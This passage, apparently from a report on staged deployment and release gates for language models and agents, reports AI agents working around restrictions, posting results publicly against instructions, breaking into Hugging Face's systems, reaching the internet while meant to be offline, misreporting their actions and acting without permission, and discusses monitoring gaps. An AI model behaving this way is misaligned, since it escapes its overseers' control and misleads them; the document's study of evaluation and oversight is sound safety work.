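As with the sycophancy scores for GPT-5, any harm the grader misses is absent from the counts both before and after release. The reported accuracy therefore measures only how well the simulation predicts the grader's verdicts on live traffic.

Several graders also depend on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's category of fabricated facts, for example, covers cases where the reasoning indicates that a statement is false but the answer presents it as true. If future models leave out that reasoning, the forecast and the live rate will both fall even if the models are no more honest.

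#### Outsiders have older data

Researchers outside the company don't have its logs, so Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is accurate enough to pick out behaviours that deserve closer study, but not to check a company's claim that a rate rose by a fifth.

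Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When the graders worked without it, the average error for the misalignment categories was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside audit before release would need access to the candidate model, which only the company can grant.

### How many conversations does a rare behaviour need?

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. If a behaviour has probability *p* in each message, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* messages is

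1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, the number of messages sampled, *n*, has to be about 3/*p*, where *p* is the fraction of messages in which the behaviour occurs. A behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages therefore requires a sample of about 600,000 messages. The table applies the same rule to other rates and shows how many cases would occur each day on a service that handles a billion messages a day.

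| Rate of the behaviour | Messages for a 95% chance of one case | Cases per day in live use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 |

A behaviour at OpenAI's limit would therefore occur 5,000 times a day. That would hardly matter for a clumsy joke, but it would be a disaster if the model were encouraging suicide, and a large simulation could easily miss it.

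Measuring the rate of a behaviour also takes far more data than seeing it once. To estimate a rate of one in 200,000 to within about 20%, a company needs roughly 100 cases, or 20 million messages. The grader also has to be very accurate. In 600,000 messages with three real cases, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 adds 60 false alarms.

Replay is still much better than a small canary for finding harmful responses. A canary that handles 10,000 messages a day would take 60 days to reach 600,000, and real people would receive any harmful responses it produced. A replay can process the same number as fast as the company's computers allow, without sending the responses to anyone.

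Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a harm occurs only when users mention distress, which 1% of messages do. If the harm occurs in one in 200,000 messages overall, it occurs in one in 2,000 of those that mention distress, and a sample of 6,000 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one case. The company can use this smaller sample only if it knows where the harm occurs. To detect unexpected behaviour, it still has to sample all kinds of conversations. OpenAI continues to use adversarial tests for rare but severe risks.

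### Gates for companies that build on another company's model

Many companies build applications on a model that another company hosts. They can't see the provider's canary results, and the provider may change the model without telling them. But they can test their own applications before they switch models or edit a prompt.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* describes a gate for a marketing assistant that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every change to the main code triggers a set of test conversations, and the gate compares five measures with fixed targets. It promotes the version if all five meet their targets, rolls it back if any falls below 70% of its target, and otherwise holds it for a person to decide.

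| Measure | Target | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | At least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept across a conversation | At least 90% | 100% |
| Response time that 95% of answers beat | Under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96–100% |
| Answers with evidence, where the task needs it | At least 80% | 50–100% |

In 38 runs over four weeks, the gate promoted 36 versions, held none and rolled back the first two for low evidence coverage. The assistant completed all its tasks in those two runs, so a gate based only on task success and speed would have promoted both, which is a good reason to measure several qualities separately.

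There is much less evidence on whether the other measures work. The context score never changed. The safety score changed only when the number of test questions did, and all runs with the same number of questions had the same score. Either no release affected safety or the tests were too coarse to detect an effect.

The targets are also so lenient that a release could lower task success from its average of 97.9% to 81% and still advance. A gate that compared each version with the previous one would detect such a drop, although a small test set would limit its precision. The test set grew from 59 to 133 questions during the trial, but even with 133, a fault affecting 1% of answers has about a one-in-four chance of not appearing.

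In a separate check, a model judge read 40 answers that had passed the gate and rejected nine, for faults such as invented product features and text that broke off early. No promoted version led to a later rollback, but the application had not yet launched, so few people could have noticed a version promoted by mistake. The trial covers one product, and the same person designed the gate and the study.

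### What planted faults can prove

A trial like this can't measure what share of faults a gate catches, because nobody knows how many faults there were. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, avoided this problem by planting two faults in an application that uses GPT-4.1 to send support tickets to the right department. One fault removed safety rules from the prompt, and the other biased the choice of department. Maiorano tested both faults on customer-support tickets and on IT tickets, with 60 tickets per test.

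| Tickets | Planted change | Policy checks passed before | Policy checks passed after | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Safety rules removed | 96.7% | 0% | Blocked |
| IT | Safety rules removed | 93.3% | 0% | Blocked |
| Customer support | Biased routing | 96.7% | 88.3% | Blocked |
| IT | Biased routing | 93.3% | 91.5% | Blocked |

The gate combines quality, cost and speed in a weighted score but treats policy compliance as a hard limit, much like a critical metric in Kayenta. It blocked all four planted faults.

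Two of them were very easy to catch, because removing the safety rules took the pass rate to zero. The fall from 93.3% to 91.5% in the last row is about one extra failure in 60 tickets, and the other quality scores also fell by no more than three points. If tickets passed independently, an unchanged prompt would do at least one ticket worse in about 43% of repeat tests. A gate that stops a release over such a small difference will also stop many harmless releases. Maiorano reports no test of an unchanged prompt against itself, so the rate of false stops is unknown.

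Four successes are also a small sample. A gate that catches only half of all faults would catch four out of four about 6% of the time, even if the planted faults were typical of real ones. They probably weren't, because the person who plants a fault knows what the gate measures. Removing the safety rules and then counting broken safety rules shows that the gate can catch a fault it directly measures, but not that it would detect flattery, a forgotten preference or a habit nobody has thought of.

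In a more demanding trial, someone other than the gate's designer would plant the faults, make some of them subtle, and mix in unchanged versions of the model. The people running the gate would not know which versions had faults. Past incidents are a good source of faults because they have already got past someone's checks.

### Behavioural contracts and small test sets

Changing the model can also cause problems even when nobody has planted a fault. On finance questions with supplied documents, Maiorano found that GPT-5.2 scored 0.39 for faithfulness to the documents, compared with 0.78 for the older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Nobody had adapted the prompt to the newer model. Maiorano also suspects that GPT-5.2 paraphrased more and that the automatic score penalised this, so its answers may not have been that much worse.

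*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that companies write down what they need from a hosted model before they test a new one. A behavioural contract states the requirements, a set of tests covers each type of risk, and a compatibility gate sends any violation to a person for review. In its example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, produce correctly formatted data every time, and never write code that fails a security test.

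The trial behind the proposal used 25 prompts on seven Claude models, with three to five runs per prompt. It found changes that would break an application, such as writing a program in JavaScript when the prompt required Python. But the thresholds came from intuition, and a few runs can't establish that something happens "every time". A model that breaks the format in one response out of ten will pass all five runs 59% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than 1% of responses, a company needs about 300 responses with no violations.

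Small test sets can catch large faults but may miss smaller ones. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them. It passed 26 of 30 cases (87%), but only nine (30%) after the researcher added general advice to the user's prompt. With 30 cases per version, a simple comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 87% only if the new score is about 56% or lower.

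These gates work best when the provider offers dated versions and the customer chooses when to switch. If the provider changes the model without changing its name, every user of the application already has the new behaviour by the time a test fails. The customer can then only edit its prompt, switch to another model or turn the feature off, so it needs to run the tests regularly and have a substitute ready.

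### When to retrain, alert or roll back

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, from November 2026, sets out rules for deciding what to do after a failed test. It addresses drift, in which an old model's predictions get worse as the world changes. The paper covers conventional classifiers, which sort items into categories and later receive the correct answers, and doesn't test language models.

The framework retrains the model only if a detector has signalled drift, at least 70% of the recent data have verified labels, and accuracy has clearly fallen. If there are signs of trouble but not all three conditions are met, it alerts a person and keeps the current model. A retrained model first serves 20% of traffic and then all of it, while the old model stays ready. The framework rolls back if the new model is less accurate than the old one by a set margin, if the incoming data look corrupted, or if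 the new model does worse than always guessing the most common category.

Final promotion depends only on the cases in which exactly one of the two models is right:

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

where *a* is the number that only the new model got right and *b* the number that only the old one got right. The framework promotes the new model if *z* is at least 1. With 55 such cases for the new model and 45 for the old, *z* is exactly 1. That is a much lower standard than the usual 5% test, and an unchanged model would meet it about one time in six.

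The researchers compared the framework with six simpler policies on 13 data streams, including five they had altered to contain known changes or faults. The framework did worse than a simpler policy in some cases, although they had expected it to do at least as well in all of them. When retraining costs were low, policies that retrained often did best. At higher costs, the framework beat three of the simpler policies at once on four streams, but only within a limited range of costs.

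Removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams when a retrain was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, probably because the canary delays updates. At the default settings, the two canary stages delay each update by about 3,700 predictions, and the outdated model still makes four out of five predictions during the first stage. A canary protects users only if the old version is safe to keep using during the delay, which is usually true of a chat assistant but not of a fraud detector that criminals have learned to evade.

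The framework also can't transfer directly to a chat assistant, because most answers never receive a verified label and its rules require a rollback when a canary's labels take too long to arrive. A company would first need a grader accurate enough to supply the missing labels.

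## Staged deployment of long-running agents, 2026

Replay and most of the other tests so far evaluate one response at a time. That suits a chat assistant, because the user normally reads each answer before acting on it. An agent is a model that pursues a goal through many actions, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. It may work for hours without anyone checking, and a series of acceptable steps can have an unacceptable result. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer list, write a summary of it and share a folder with a contractor. If it puts the summary in that folder, private data leave the company even though each step looked routine.

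### How a small risk grows over a run

If each action independently has a probability *p* = 0.01% of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in a run of *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance of finding a rare behaviour in *n* replayed messages.

| Actions in the run | Chance of at least one harmful act |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 39% |
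| 50,000 | 99.3% |

If each action independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a gate that graded 1,000 separate actions would find nothing wrong about 90% of the time, yet 39% of runs with 5,000 actions would include a harmful action. To keep the share of these runs with a harmful action below 1%, the chance per action would have to be about 1 in 500,000.

Real actions are rarely independent. If harmful acts come in bursts of ten, they occur in only about 5% of the 5,000-action runs at the same average rate. Persistence instead raises the share of runs affected. Suppose an agent meets a restriction it should respect, and each attempt to get past it has a 1% chance of success. An agent that gives up after five attempts succeeds 5% of the time, while one that makes 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time. The rate per action therefore doesn't determine the rate per run, which a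 company can learn only by testing complete runs.

More actions also cause more false alarms, just as more metrics do. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions will interrupt over 99% of harmless runs that are 5,000 actions long.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model after a small number of monitored internal uses revealed behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. The model sometimes worked around restrictions to reach its goal, and in one case it posted results publicly although its instructions allowed only an internal channel.

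Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met such restrictions, so evaluations designed for shorter tasks were a poor guide to how a model that kept trying would behave.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents. It also found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and trained this model to keep following them. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

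OpenAI tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and it judged all the missed actions to be low-severity. OpenAI gave no counts, and the test used known failures, so the result is weak evidence that the safeguards would catch new ones. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks.

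The limited deployment worked as a canary should, because OpenAI found the problem before more people had access to the model. This depended on monitoring and on people willing to pause the deployment, since the evaluations alone would not have stopped it.

### Rolling back a model leaves its actions in place

OpenAI quickly closed the public post, an entry in an open contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One of those six came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The idea that spread was useful, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if the agent had published a password.

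A company can restore an old model in minutes, but that doesn't undo what the new model did, which the company must deal with separately. It can restore an edited file from a saved copy and ask for a mistaken payment back, but it can't undo an email that someone has already read. It also has to decide what to do with runs in progress, because stopping one partway may leave a database only partly updated.

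Actions with lasting effects can also distort the comparison with a control group. If an agent in the canary group damages code that agents in the control group also use, both groups do worse and the measured difference between them shrinks.

Harm can also occur long after an agent's first bad step. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring in the replay raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, and more than 30 hours before the break-in. A one-day soak that checked only for completed harm would have ended before the break-in. The replay is encouraging, but, like the test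 of the July safeguards, it used a known failure.

An early alert helps only if someone acts on it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI set a rule for likely violations of critical security boundaries: staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to be offline reached the internet. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Yet Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the run didn't stop until about two and a half hours after the alert. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 900 more actions in that time. Mint doesn't explain the delay, but if the August rule applied to this alert, the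 run continued about two hours too long.

OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's further output within 35 seconds of a command, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The control is useful, but it doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to use it. A gate could remove that delay by pausing the run at the first serious alert and letting a person restart it, though this would cause more false stops.

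### GPT-6.1 Astra: a launch that tests did stop

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, because of internal test results.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited Astra as an example of the company holding back a model when it needs more time to meet safety standards.

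Most of the detail comes from press reports. The Wall Street Journal, quoted at length in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported Jain as saying that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it would push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The Journal also reported that OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base. Mint adds that the model had improved on "laziness", a tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Some coverage discusses the September internet incident alongside this decision, but OpenAI said that incident involved a different model.

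An agent that rarely gives up or stops to ask will often finish more tasks. A gate that measured only completed tasks might therefore have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra, much as approval ratings favoured the GPT-4o update in April 2025. This time OpenAI had measured the unwanted behaviour, and it stopped the launch because of the result. Neither its statements nor these reports give the scores or say whether the model crossed a preset limit. The case is good evidence that behavioural tests can stop a commercial release, but the decision may have rested on people's judgement. Because the model was not released, the harm that the decision prevented is also hard to estimate.

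### What a gate for agents would measure

Take an invented agent that pays a company's suppliers. The table lists six measures for its gate.

| Measure | What the gate counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Results per run | Complete runs that finish the task without harm | The agent pays a month's invoices correctly |
| Actions outside the authorised scope | Steps that nobody had allowed | It changes a supplier's bank details |
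| False reports | Runs in which the agent's account differs from the log | It reports a failed payment as complete |
| Near misses | Harmful attempts that a block, a time limit or luck stopped | It pays an invoice twice, but the bank rejects the second payment |
| Exposure | Actions and hours at each level of permission | 3,000 payments in 150 hours |
| Monitoring coverage | Share of actions that the monitor examined | 2,990 of 3,000 payments |

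Several of these resemble evaluations OpenAI already runs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests from its GPT-6.2 system cards, including ones that check whether agents bypass restrictions, misrepresent obstacles, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Such tests seem more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often they will misbehave in live use. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being judged respected warnings more often in live use than in comparable tests, but models with better test scores still tended to do better in live use.

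#### Counting exposure

The share of users who have the new version is the usual measure of exposure, but it is a poor measure for agents because it doesn't account for how long they run. A new version that works ten times as long as the old one may take nearly as many actions for 1% of users as the old one takes for 10%.

The choice of unit can also change which version looks safer. Suppose the old version takes 500 actions per run and one in 10,000 is harmful, while the new version takes 2,000 actions per run and one in 20,000 is harmful. The new version is half as risky per action, but the share of runs with a harmful act rises from 4.9% to 9.5%. If each new run also does four times as much work, the risk for a given amount of work is half what it was. A gate should report all these figures, and the company should decide before the rollout which one to set a limit on.

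#### Near misses

Near misses are more common than harm, so they give earlier evidence of a change. Suppose 0.1% of runs cause harm, 2% include a near miss, and an update doubles both rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a 5% false-positive rate, a gate needs about 23,500 runs of each version if it counts harm alone, but about 1,140 if it counts near misses.

This works only while the two rates move together. If an agent gets better at getting past the blocks, some near misses become actual harm, so the near-miss count can fall while harm rises. It is safer to count every harmful attempt, whether or not it succeeds. thezvi argues for the same rule, saying that an incident begins with the intent or attempt, even if a safeguard prevents it or the model abandons it.

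Severity ratings also depend on whether they measure actual or potential damage. In its July replay, OpenAI rated as low severity a command that timed out but would otherwise have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop. The command did no damage, but a rating based on what it could have done would be higher.

#### Coverage of the monitoring

A count of zero is reassuring only if the monitor was working. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. A gate should treat unmonitored actions as missing evidence and hold the rollout.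 Kayenta, by contrast, excludes metrics without data from its score by default.

Full coverage also costs money. Help Net Security puts OpenAI's expanded monitoring at about 20% on top of the computing that it monitors.

#### Permissions that widen in steps

With an agent, the company can expand both the group of users and what each user's copy may do. The payment agent might first draft payments for a person to send, then pay known suppliers up to $100 at a time, and later up to $10,000.

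Such limits cap the damage even when nobody knows how often the agent fails. If the agent makes 20 payments an hour and the company takes two and a half hours to stop it, up to 50 bad payments can go out, worth at most $5,000 at the $100 limit. Stopping it within 30 minutes cuts that maximum to $1,000. At the $10,000 limit, the same delays could cost $500,000 and $100,000, so the company needs to be able to stop the agent faster before raising the limit.

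Good behaviour at one permission level is limited evidence about the next, since an agent that can only draft payments cannot send a wrong one. The soak period should therefore restart with each new permission and last for a minimum number of both actions and hours. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, may need a person's approval at every level.

OpenAI's stages are similar. A model starts in a closed research environment without live internet access, and employees then use it for practical work before OpenAI releases it to customers. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move. Employee use already carries risk, because employees can give the model access to the internet, internal messages, code and infrastructure.

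### A written argument above the metrics

The reasoning that connects the six measures can be wrong even when all six look good. Some safety specialists therefore want companies to write that reasoning down in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

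For example, such an argument might justify letting the payment agent send up to $100 at a time. The agent never attempted an unauthorised payment in 300 test runs, so with 95% confidence it attempts one in fewer than 1% of runs. In a separate test, the monitor missed 10% of such attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives harm in fewer than 0.1% of runs, with a loss of at most $5,000 each time.

The multiplication assumes that the monitor misses the agent's real attempts no more often than it misses the examples in its test. If the agent mostly makes the kind of attempt that the monitor misses, the figure could be close to 1%. A dashboard would show two passing scores but not this assumption. Anyone making the argument in writing has to state it, and a reviewer can then ask for the monitor to be tested on attempts that agents actually made.

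OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes structured safety documents, called safety cases, as a condition for continuing any large reinforcement learning run. It covers technical safeguards, operating rules and the investigation of incidents. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes some of the rules. Several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run. Those in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert about it in time.

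A company should also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or to grade other models. Otherwise it can withdraw the model and still pass its behaviour on to the next one. This rule would have helped with OpenAI's goblins.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines covered training but not internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It accepted that these requirements slow its releases.

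OpenAI itself raises one of the main objections to safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody could predict. The behaviour that led to the pause reported in July was an example of this unpredictability, and a safety case written beforehand would have cited evaluations that did not capture it.

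thezvi thinks the full set of guidelines would be a large improvement but still not a sufficient safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries about an approach that works by listing risks. A long list can look complete and still leave out the fault that matters. This is a good reason to keep the canary and the permission limits even when the argument seems sound, since they limit the damage from faults that nobody listed.

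The company that writes the argument also wants to release the model. The managers who hold a veto at OpenAI all work for the company, and the veto helps only if they are willing to use it. Outside review could reduce this conflict of interest. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will get access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems.

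Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

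Four months is also long compared with the time between releases. OpenAI had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, the month after GPT-6 Astra. A review on Apollo's schedule can examine whether OpenAI's tests and monitoring are trustworthy, but OpenAI would have to wait for the results if it wanted to use them to decide on a particular launch.
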